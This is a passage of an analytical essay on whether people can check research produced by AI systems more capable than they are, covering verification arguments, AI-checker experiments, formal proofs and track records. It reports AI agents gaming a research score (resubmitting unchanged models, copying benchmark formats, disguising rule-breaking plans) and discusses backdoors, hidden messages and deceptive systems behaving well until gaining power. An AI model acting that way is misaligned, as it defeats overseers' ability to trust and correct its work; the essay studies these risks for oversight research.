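A third objection draws on Steve Newman's *When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts essay on the assumptions behind *AI 2027*. Newman writes that AI researchers have plenty of ideas but can't judge in advance which will work. They have to train a model with the change to see whether it improves, and even researchers with especially good taste often guess wrong. He offers this as background to how AI systems might speed up research, but it also bears on supervision. If a superhuman researcher also has to run experiments, its ideas have to pass tests whose outcomes people can see. In *AI 2027*, computing power for experiments limits the company's progress, and results go up the chain to human staff.

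But better taste makes this record less useful. Newman illustrates how AI systems could make research 2,500 times faster by multiplying four improvements (10 × 5 × 2 × 25): choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each one, eliminating bugs that might otherwise waste half of all experiments, and using 25 times less computing power per experiment. If a system learns five times as much as people do from the same experiment, people can see everything that happened and still miss most of what it implies. They also see only the experiments the system chose to run, so a flaw in a safety method may never show up if the system doesn't run the test that would expose it.

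Experiments correct errors only if people can be wrong for a while without serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues credit science's progress to repeated testing, which works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment research, a company that wrongly concludes its new system is safe may release it before any experiment reveals the mistake. Newman's point therefore applies to capabilities research, where a bad idea wastes computing time and people can tell from the next model whether the work succeeded. It applies much less when the release itself is the decisive experiment.

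### The premise still in dispute

Premise 3 remains the hardest to settle. Experts are poor at rating untried ideas whether or not AI systems know more than they do, and developers can weaken premise 4 by rewarding measured outcomes where they exist. But nobody knows how often experts would make the same mistakes when judging research by an AI system better than they are, or how many of their mistakes they would correct with time and the system's explanations. People who expect independent mistakes and clear explanations will think checking the research is a large but manageable job, while those who expect every expert to have the same blind spot will doubt that experts are able to check it.

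An experiment could measure this for current systems. Many reviewers with different training would rate a set of AI proposals, and other researchers would then carry out the proposals and measure the results. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation between their average rating and the outcome should keep rising towards 1 as more reviewers join. If it levels off early, the ceiling shows how much error they share. In the model with r = 0.3, a ceiling of 0.71 means that a tenth of the error is shared. Si and colleagues had only four or five reviewers for each of 43 finished projects and used opinions for the final scores, so their data can't show where the ceiling is.

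## Is checking research easier than producing it?

Many people who expect supervision to keep working argue that checking work is generally easier than producing it. If that holds for research, a supervisor with worse taste than an AI system could still tell the system's good research from its bad. Checking is easier for some kinds of work but not others, and researchers disagree about whether it is easier for AI research, especially alignment research.

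### Sudoku, factoring and NP

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and checking one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Similarly, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. If the number has 600 digits, no known method would let today's computers factor it in a lifetime, but they could still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second.

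Computer scientists have a formal version of the idea. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

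*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies these classes to the tasks people give language models. Some tasks resemble problems in P or NP, but on others people disagree about which answers are acceptable. The paper includes a proof that no fixed checking rule can always be right on those tasks, because the correct verdict depends on information the rule isn't given, such as who is judging. Reviewers also disagree a great deal about untried research ideas. But trying a training method can settle a disagreement about whether it works, while people may never agree on which of two jokes is funnier.

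### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) connects the gap in difficulty between doing a task and checking it to how AI systems learn, and gives examples of large, small and negative gaps. Writing the code behind Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any user can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

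People can make checking easier still by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a maths competition quick to mark, and a thorough set of test cases lets people check a program without reading its code. Wen and colleagues prepared in this way when they put the correct answers for their weak-to-strong project on a server.

According to Wei's verifier's law, the ease of training an AI system to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on this problem by guessing and checking. The table compares the five conditions with two examples from AI safety research, using figures from Wen and colleagues, Baig and colleagues, and Si and colleagues.

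| Condition | Testing a weak-to-strong training method | Choosing between untried research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, a higher performance gap recovered | Rarely; safety researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion |
| A check takes seconds | No, a training run takes up to two hours | No, trying an idea often takes months |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, with enough chips | Only with many researchers |
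| The check closely tracks real quality | Partly; a method that scored 0.78 on small models gained half a point on a large one | Poorly; ratings before the experiments barely predicted ratings afterwards |
| The check ranks answers by quality | Yes | Only through people's scores |

The law is a rule of thumb, and Wei does not measure the proportion. He points out that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But he notes that benchmarks that don't meet them are unlikely to become popular, so this evidence covers few tasks that are hard to check.

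If the law is roughly right, AI systems will overtake people first on tasks where people can check the answers. Superhuman taste in safety research would come later, since developers would have few checkable answers to train it on. Jaffe and Sherburn's results fit this so far, because AI models matched or beat the experts only on tasks with quick, reliable scores. The law would be less reassuring if skills carried over to other tasks, because a system that learned taste from thousands of scored experiments might apply it to problems that have no score and outdo its supervisors on work they can't check.

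Better checking also leaves part of the human work in place. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contains a simple model of how much human effort (H) goes into a task that takes E hours when the task is new and hard to check automatically, as frontier research is:

H ≈ (share of the task that is new + cost of checking each hour of work) × E

If half of a 100-hour project is new and checking takes 0.2 hours per hour of work, people spend 70 hours on it. If checking takes no time, they still spend 50, because people can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. The model assumes that people must supply whatever is new. An AI system with superhuman taste would supply the new part itself, and people would then have to check that too.

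The generator–validator gap concerns whether a model agrees with itself, not whether checking is easier than producing. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) describes a test that asks a model for something, such as a funnier version of a sentence, and then asks the same model whether the new version is funnier. *RankAlign* (2025) extends the comparison to a whole set of possible answers, and *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats the generator and validator as one model with two different prompts. A model can agree with itself and be wrong both times, so closing this gap would not show a supervisor that the model's research is good.

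### The case for checking alignment research

When Jan Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, he made the general rule that evaluation is easier than generation part of the company's plan. AI systems would produce most of the alignment research, and people would concentrate on evaluating it. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that the rule holds in many fields. For example, spectators can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge their staff in far less time than the work takes.

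His example from academic research is the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to produce, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Even so, the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject and 94% of decisions about which papers deserved special prominence.

The 77% agreement is real evidence, but it is only 12 points above what chance would produce. The 94% is hardly evidence, because each committee picked only about 3% of the papers for a talk. Committees picking that many at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time. NeurIPS reviewers also judge finished papers with results, so their agreement doesn't show how well they would choose between untried research directions.

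Leike does not claim that his examples prove the rule for alignment research, and he lists exceptions. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine. Deliberately misleading work may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, he describes a way to plant a back door in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, which a reviewer who hadn't heard of the trick would miss. If a supervisor can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

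Leike's best argument is about research by people. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI company would have to find the solution for itself. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people could evaluate work beyond their own ability, he calls that outcome "rough and also weird".

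The argument shows that people must be able to recognise some good alignment research for the field to progress, but not that they can reject bad research. In the discussion of his earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter thought that people are generally too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, citing the history of philosophy and cryptography. Another pointed out that people's proposals contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them to be misleading. Training an AI system on human ratings would select for proposals that look sound but aren't.

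Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, appeals to experience. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives no detailed argument there, and says his main hopes for alignment don't depend on the point. He also concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, whereas engineers usually settle disagreements by seeing what works. This weakens the comparison with other fields, because some of the most important questions may depend on careful reasoning, without experiments to correct it.

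### Yudkowsky's denial

Christiano was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who lists reasons to expect disaster in *AGI Ruin*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. One reason he gives is that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". A pivotal output is a plan, design or other output decisive enough to save the world from dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky argues that people can already carry out any plan they can fully work out for themselves. If no such plan is enough, a decisive one must rely on something the AI knows and people don't, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. An AI whose plans they could fully predict would be much weaker than they are in that field. A capable AI might also choose its outputs to deceive them. He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner.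 They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws they haven't discovered.

But they could feel the cold air once someone switched the machine on. As the factoring example shows, people can check an answer without knowing how it works or how anyone found it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly distinguishes verifying an outcome from understanding the system that produced it. People can safely use AI to predict how proteins fold, because they can check the prediction without knowing how the system made it. Thalidomide is the opposite case, since chemists made the drug before biologists could check its long-term side effects.

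Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for plans whose outcome is known only when it's too late to correct mistakes. It leaves open the possibility that people can check some of the smaller pieces of research that lead up to a decisive result, and Christiano expects AI systems to contribute many of those before they become catastrophically dangerous.

The two sides reach different conclusions, but both think researchers now have trouble judging progress on at least some alignment work. Yudkowsky writes that the alignment field can't recognise real progress when it happens. Leike says that the best available test of conceptual work is whether other researchers think it is progress, and that they largely disagree about this. He proposes finding and working on problems where people can measure improvement, even imperfectly.

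### Wentworth's halting problem

Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, thinks people trust the rule because they mostly consider problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computer science, the task of writing a program that eventually stops rather than running forever. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so verification is impossible in general.

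Most of the replies accept the example but dispute its relevance. One commenter compares it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but whoever asked for it can tell the builder to make it higher. In the same way, someone who receives a program that may or may not stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously does, such as a program with no loops or repeated calls to itself.

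Another commenter says the generator should have to supply a proof along with the program. Checking that 8,051 is the product of two primes is easy if the person who made the number also supplies 83 and 97, but otherwise it means factoring the number. The difficulty arises because the checker lacks information that the producer had. Supervisors can reduce this difficulty by requiring AI systems to show the evidence for their conclusions, provided the systems can put it into a form people can follow.

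For a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem again. But this doesn't help a supervisor who could not have done the research herself.

The commenters who defend Wentworth focus on deliberate deception, where a checker has to handle every submission but a producer needs only one to get through. One commenter argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't need to catch every problem, and that nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Someone replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either.

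A more useful distinction, from software security, is between confirming a flaw and ruling out all flaws. If someone shows a reviewer a security hole in a program, she can usually confirm it quickly. To confirm that the program has no holes, she has to consider every possible attack. Fixing each hole that people find doesn't show that none are left. Similarly, a reviewer can prove that an AI system's plan contains a hidden message by finding one, but she can't rule one out just because she found none.

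Leike wants AI assistants to look for flaws in alignment research, so that people have only the easier task of confirming the flaws the assistants report. People could then use any research whose flaws they would recognise once pointed out. He says that one of the main difficulties is knowing which research meets this condition, and that he doesn't know how to tell.

### What it costs to reject work one can't follow

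Reviewers can get around the halting problem by sending back any work they can't follow, and engineers already use this approach. One commenter gives the example of websites that don't let users submit HTML, the language of web pages, because harmful HTML can be hard to spot. The sites instead accept a simpler format that can do less.

Leike applies the policy to AI research. Suppose an AI system writes code that depends on a certain number being prime, and it has a reliable intuition that the number is prime but can't give any evidence. The supervisor should throw the code out, even though it may be correct. People might then have to use much slower code or do the task themselves, and Leike calls this loss of efficiency an alignment tax. He thinks a high tax is acceptable for research because a system used only inside the company doesn't compete with other products.

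The policy works best when AI systems can produce plenty of alternatives, because rejecting good work then wastes only computing time. Suppose a fifth of the proposals are good. A generous reviewer accepts 90% of the good proposals and 30% of the bad ones, while a strict reviewer accepts 30% and 1% respectively. About 43% of the proposals the generous reviewer accepts are good, compared with 88% for the strict reviewer.

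share of accepted proposals that are good = (good × accepted) ÷ (good × accepted + bad × accepted)

The share of accepted proposals that are good is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, for the generous reviewer and 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.008), or 88%, for the strict one. The strict reviewer needs three times as many proposals to get the same number of good ones, but most of those she accepts are good. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter argued that, in general, avoiding bad proposals matters much more than finding every good one, since computing power can make up for the good ones that reviewers miss. The commenter thought it unlikely, though, that unaided people could reliably keep out the bad ones.

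The strict reviewer rejects proposals that confuse her, but this doesn't protect her from proposals that seem clear and are wrong. If training on her ratings teaches a system to write such proposals, and she accepts 10% of bad proposals instead of 1%, then only 43% of the proposals she accepts are good. She would do no better than the generous reviewer, and would still reject most of the good proposals.

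How easily a system could fool a reviewer depends partly on how long the reviewer looks. One commenter supposed that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising to a human reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, so a system choosing at random among the promising ones would almost always fail. Another replied that the same count would apply to proposals by people, who sometimes write good ones, so counting alone proves little. That commenter expected tricking a reviewer to be easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short, but thought good work would quickly become easier with a long evaluation and well-informed critics. Nobody in the discussion had measured this for alignment research.

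Rejecting proposals that people can't follow also loses more good research as the difference in taste grows. If an AI system has better taste because it sees value in directions that people see no reason to pursue, a supervisor who insists on following the reasoning will reject exactly those proposals. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain accepts a similar loss when it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read but which speeds up research much less.

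### Easier and easy

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another of Wentworth's posts, traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. He thinks most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he wouldn't notice when buying them. A chair may feel comfortable in the shop and give its owner a sore neck months later. Sellers have little reason to fix a fault that buyers don't notice. By the same reasoning, people who delegate alignment research to AI would get work that does well on whatever they know how to check but has important flaws they don't know how to check for.

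A reply to the post separates Christiano's claim, that checking is easier than producing, from the claim Wentworth mostly attacks, that checking is easy. The owner of the chair may have missed its faults, but she would still find it harder to build a better chair than to spot them. Wentworth answers that one property people can't check is enough to cause disaster if their survival depends on it.

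Both claims are right, but supervision depends on Wentworth's. Suppose a project takes an expert 10,000 hours to do and 1,000 hours to check. Checking is ten times easier, but a supervisor with a week to decide still can't do it. If she lacks the competence to check the work, no amount of time would be enough. The rule that checking is easier than producing also usually compares what the same person can produce and check. A supervisor of a superhuman researcher has to check what the system can produce, and Leike claims only that people with AI help have an advantage over "similarly smart" AI systems.

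### Experiments with AI verifiers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how the quality of checking changes with the ability of the producer, using language models in both roles. Fifteen models each made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then checked a sample of answers from all the models, writing out its reasoning and giving a verdict without seeing the correct answer.

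Verifiers were more likely to accept correct answers on easier problems, though they were not consistently better at rejecting wrong ones. Verifiers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but greater solving ability stopped helping on hard problems. In maths, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at around 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On hard reasoning problems, the verifiers did worse than guessing.

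The third was the ability of the model that produced the answers. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same series, so they may miss some of the same errors, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for nearly all the verifiers.

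A supervisor can still be better off with a stronger producer despite the drop in detection. Suppose a weak model gets half its answers wrong and a strong model gets a tenth wrong. At the detection rates above, undetected wrong answers make up 16% of the weak model's output and about 8% of the strong model's. The supervisor catches a smaller share of the strong model's errors but ends up with fewer of them. The comparison favors the strong model only if its errors are honest mistakes and no more harmful than the weak model's.

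Checking also works less well when the checker resembles the producer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more accurate a model's answers became when a verifier discarded the ones it judged wrong. Models gained little from checking their own answers, and stronger models gained no more than weaker ones. Models gained most from verifiers in a different model family. Verification helped more on mathematical and logical tasks than on others. AI checkers therefore have the same weakness as the reviewers in the selection model, since they miss errors they share with the producer.

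*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more encouraging. In its test, three models checked their own solutions to open-ended problems in advanced maths, and people marked each step. The share of steps the models judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This is a modest standard, though. If 70% of the steps are right, a verifier that approves everything will judge 70% of them correctly, so the result shows only that the models' checking was better than automatic approval.

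None of these experiments had human checkers, and most of the models in them are much weaker than those of late 2026. The experiments also used problems with known answers, because the researchers needed to know when a checker was wrong. They support the limited conclusions that a checker of fixed ability can miss a growing share of a producer's errors as the producer improves, and that a better checker doesn't always solve this.

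### Which gap the claim in AI 2027 needs

Si and colleagues' follow-up study gives rough figures for AI research. Carrying out an idea took a researcher 103 hours on average, while reading the finished project took each reviewer less than an hour. Finished projects are therefore much faster to check than to produce, though reviewers still disagree about them. Untried ideas are harder to check than to produce, because an AI system can generate thousands of them quickly, but the dependable way to check one is to carry it out.

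Good taste is valuable because a researcher who knows which ideas are likely to fail doesn't have to try them all. A supervisor who lacks her taste can check a choice only by running the experiment or by waiting to see whether her choices keep working out.

For people to lose the ability to judge AI research, the gap in difficulty between producing and checking it must therefore shrink or reverse for choosing directions. The gap can stay large for finished, measurable results, such as a faster training program or a better score on hidden data. Most of Leike's and Christiano's examples are finished things that people can inspect or use, so both men can be right about those while *AI 2027* is right about directions. The reversal also doesn't require superhuman AI, because it already exists for ideas that people write.

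With superhuman taste, more would depend on choices that people can't check in advance. In capabilities research, AI systems that run experiments cheaply turn research directions into results sooner, which makes the choices easier to check. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* treats the difficulty of evaluation as a central obstacle in alignment research, and stresses that some parts of the field are easier to evaluate than others. People can score a training method within hours. But if an AI system proposes a research programme and says that it covers every serious way the next model could go wrong, people face the same difficulty as the reviewer looking for security holes. One missing danger would refute the claim, and they may not know what to look for.

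## What could people still verify?

People can check some of an AI system's research even if they can't judge its research ideas. A supervisor who could never have thought of a proof can still run a program that checks every line of it. She has no such program for checking the system's argument that the next model will be safe. The table ranks eight kinds of research output roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

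| Output | What people can check | Who or what checks it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Every logical step | A small program | Whether the theorem is the one people meant, and whether it matters |
| Score on a held-out test | Performance on questions kept out of training | A scoring program or an AI judge | Anything the test doesn't measure |
| Reproduced experiment | Whether the same procedure gives the same result | Anyone with the code and computing power | Whether the experiment suits the question |
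| Prediction registered in advance | Whether the result came out as forecast | Anyone who can read the result | Whether the prediction was easy or important |
| Long record of choices | How often the choices beat someone else's | Whoever carries out both options | Rare disasters, and choices unlike those in the record |
| Explanation | Whether people can use it on new cases | The people who receive it | Whether it gives the system's real reasons |
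| Conceptual argument | Whether each step seems to follow | Experts in the subject | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Claim that a successor system is safe | The evidence for the claim | Experts, with tests and AI help | Dangers that nobody thought to test |

### Machine-checked proofs

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The file states a theorem and gives its proof in code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from steps it has already accepted. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2a and 2b. The kernel will accept the step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b) but reject a step to 2(a × b). The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so the person running it needs neither mathematical taste nor trust in the author.

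On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the proofs.

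OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the error and revised 14 more manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with finding it. The proof-checking kernel would have rejected the wrong sign if someone had formalised that argument.

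Confirmation of the other results has been slow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. That proof still hadn't passed review in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

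Mathematicians confirmed a much larger Lean proof in a day. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it the next day.

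The checkers did more than run Lean's kernel once. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the theorem stated in the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could prove a weaker statement, or add an assumption, and still call the result the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the broader version that Alpöge also claims.

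A written proof may not match its code. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. People who read the paper would therefore not learn the argument that was verified.

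Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses ten results that OpenAI published with formal proofs in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

AI researchers could use this kind of check for some of their work, such as proving that a faster program always gives the same output as the old one. They can't use it to prove that a model is honest, because nobody has managed to express honesty as a mathematical statement.

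### Scores on held-out tests

Developers can measure some kinds of bad behaviour even though they can't define honesty formally. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of these, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. For up to two days, they repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score.

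The score came from three to five public benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved, a measure similar to the performance gap recovered in Wen and colleagues' project.

If a method raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test where 1 is perfect, it has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is calculated by multiplying the shares together and taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents had to improve the behaviour on every benchmark to score above 0.

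A method might still work only on those benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods, which made it a less fair test of the chosen ones, since some would have won partly by luck. They therefore tested the chosen methods again with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and the same was true of models up to 4.7 times larger.

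People could learn this without judging any of the agents' ideas in advance, but they had to stop the agents from cheating. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Under the selection model described earlier, the best of ten such scores would be about 1.54 standard deviations of noise above the true value. Other agents copied the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. The monitor may have missed subtler cheating, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

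The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that people worked on. Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. The best AI score was also the highest of about 150, so luck probably raised it.

A held-out test covers only what its designers thought to measure. New kinds of failure have no benchmark yet, and some may appear only when a system works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues warn that safety research could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

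### Reproducing an experiment

A supervisor can check a reported result by running the experiment again. Kanke did this for all 415 AI-designed experiments in his study of research judgement. He deleted the results submitted with each one and reran its evaluation on a new machine. All but three ran without error and produced a number.

Rerunning the code catches invented or miscopied results, but it repeats any mistake in the code. If a program accidentally tests a model on its own training data, the second run will give the same misleading score. To catch a mistake like this, another researcher has to write new code from a description of the method. Chen and colleagues made that easier by having each agent write a short paper before training and having a separate AI monitor check that the code did what the paper described.

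Even a result that anyone can reproduce may not answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differs from what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions.

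The agents did nearly all the engineering without help and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no faked or hidden data. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, thought the agent had chosen its methods to fit its results. The personality traits it studied looked hand-picked, and one measure was potentially circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected to its main inference. The agent had looked for a few warning signs inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signs could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". Both reviewers also found the papers hard to read and saw little in them that went beyond earlier research.

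The results were real, so rerunning the code would not have exposed these faults. The reviewers found them because they knew which other experiments the agent could have tried. The reviewers scored only two papers, knew that an AI system had written them, and had their own preferred approach, so the scores may be somewhat harsh. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol), went wrong in similar ways.

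Nguyen and Africa had each spent months on the question the agent worked on. If AI systems move on to questions that no person has studied, a company will struggle to find reviewers who are as well prepared.

### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers who explain a result after seeing it can make almost any outcome look expected. Supervisors can prevent this by making the AI system commit itself before it sees the result. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to finish their short papers before training and couldn't edit them afterwards. Kanke's agents likewise committed in advance to a threshold and a forecast for each experiment.

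A supervisor without research taste can check an AI system's forecasts by counting. If the system gives an 80% chance of success to each of 50 experiments, about 40 should succeed. If only 30 do, the system is almost certainly overconfident, since an accurate forecaster would do that badly less than one time in a thousand.

Predictions that surprise people are especially useful for testing an AI system's judgement. Suppose supervisors think an experiment has a 10% chance of working, the system estimates 90%, and the experiment works. That result was nine times as likely if the system's estimate was right than if the supervisors' was. Three such successes in unrelated experiments would multiply the odds in favour of the system's judgement over the supervisors' in that kind of case by 9³ = 729. This would be good evidence that its predictions reflect something the supervisors have missed, even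 if they never learn what it is.

A system can also make safe predictions or set thresholds that are easy to reach. In Kanke's study, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the results of 52% of their sound experiments, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But the GPT models usually set a harder test by requiring a result to pass the threshold even after allowing for statistical error, so the gap doesn't make the Claude models better researchers.

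Whether a prediction turns out to be right can depend more on its threshold than on the finding. In four of Kanke's experiments, agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors harm the text it generates more than random errors of the same size. AI reviewers read all four results as evidence that the model's own errors do more harm. Three of the agents had predicted a difference of at least five points and were right, while the fourth had predicted at least eight and was wrong. Someone still has to decide what size of difference would matter, which is a judgement about the research.

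### A long record of choices

A supervisor who can't tell whether an AI system's proposed research direction is good may still be able to tell whether its past directions turned out well. In a paired trial, the system and an expert each choose a project, someone carries out both, and a measured result shows which was better. If the system is no better than the expert, it should win about half the trials.

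The number of trials needed depends on how often the system really wins. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of declaring the system better when it isn't, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage. If the system's true win rate is p, the approximate number is:

trials = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

For a win rate of 60%, this is ((0.823 + 0.412) ÷ 0.1)², or about 150. The last two columns of the table show how long the trials would take if the company ran ten at a time.

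| True win rate | Trials needed | If each trial takes three days | If each trial takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 | 6 months | 124 years |
| 60% | About 150 | 45 days | 30 years |
| 75% | 23 | 9 days | 6 years |

With 23 trials, the system passes if it wins at least 16. A large advantage shows up in a few trials, but a small one takes many, and companies can collect enough only if results arrive fast. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of experimental taste end after 40 hours of computing, but with only eight tasks, they could show a clear advantage over the experts for just one model. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years for citation counts, then found that reviewers had predicted them poorly.

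A company could run all 150 trials at once and finish in two years, but it would have to pay for 300 projects. At the 103 hours that researchers spent on each idea in the study by Si and colleagues, this comes to about 31,000 hours, or 15 years of work for one person. Two-year projects would take far more hours. By the end, the company would have replaced the system several times, so the track record would be for an old model.

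A good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a system makes 150 choices and none causes serious harm, its true rate of seriously harmful choices could still be as high as 2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system that makes thousands of choices a week would cause serious harm every week. A deceptive system could also choose well until it had more power.

People also need to see an AI system's failures. OpenAI said how many problems it had given its mathematical model but published only the results it thought worth sharing. Sutherland argues that it should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't work out which kinds of problem the model is good at.

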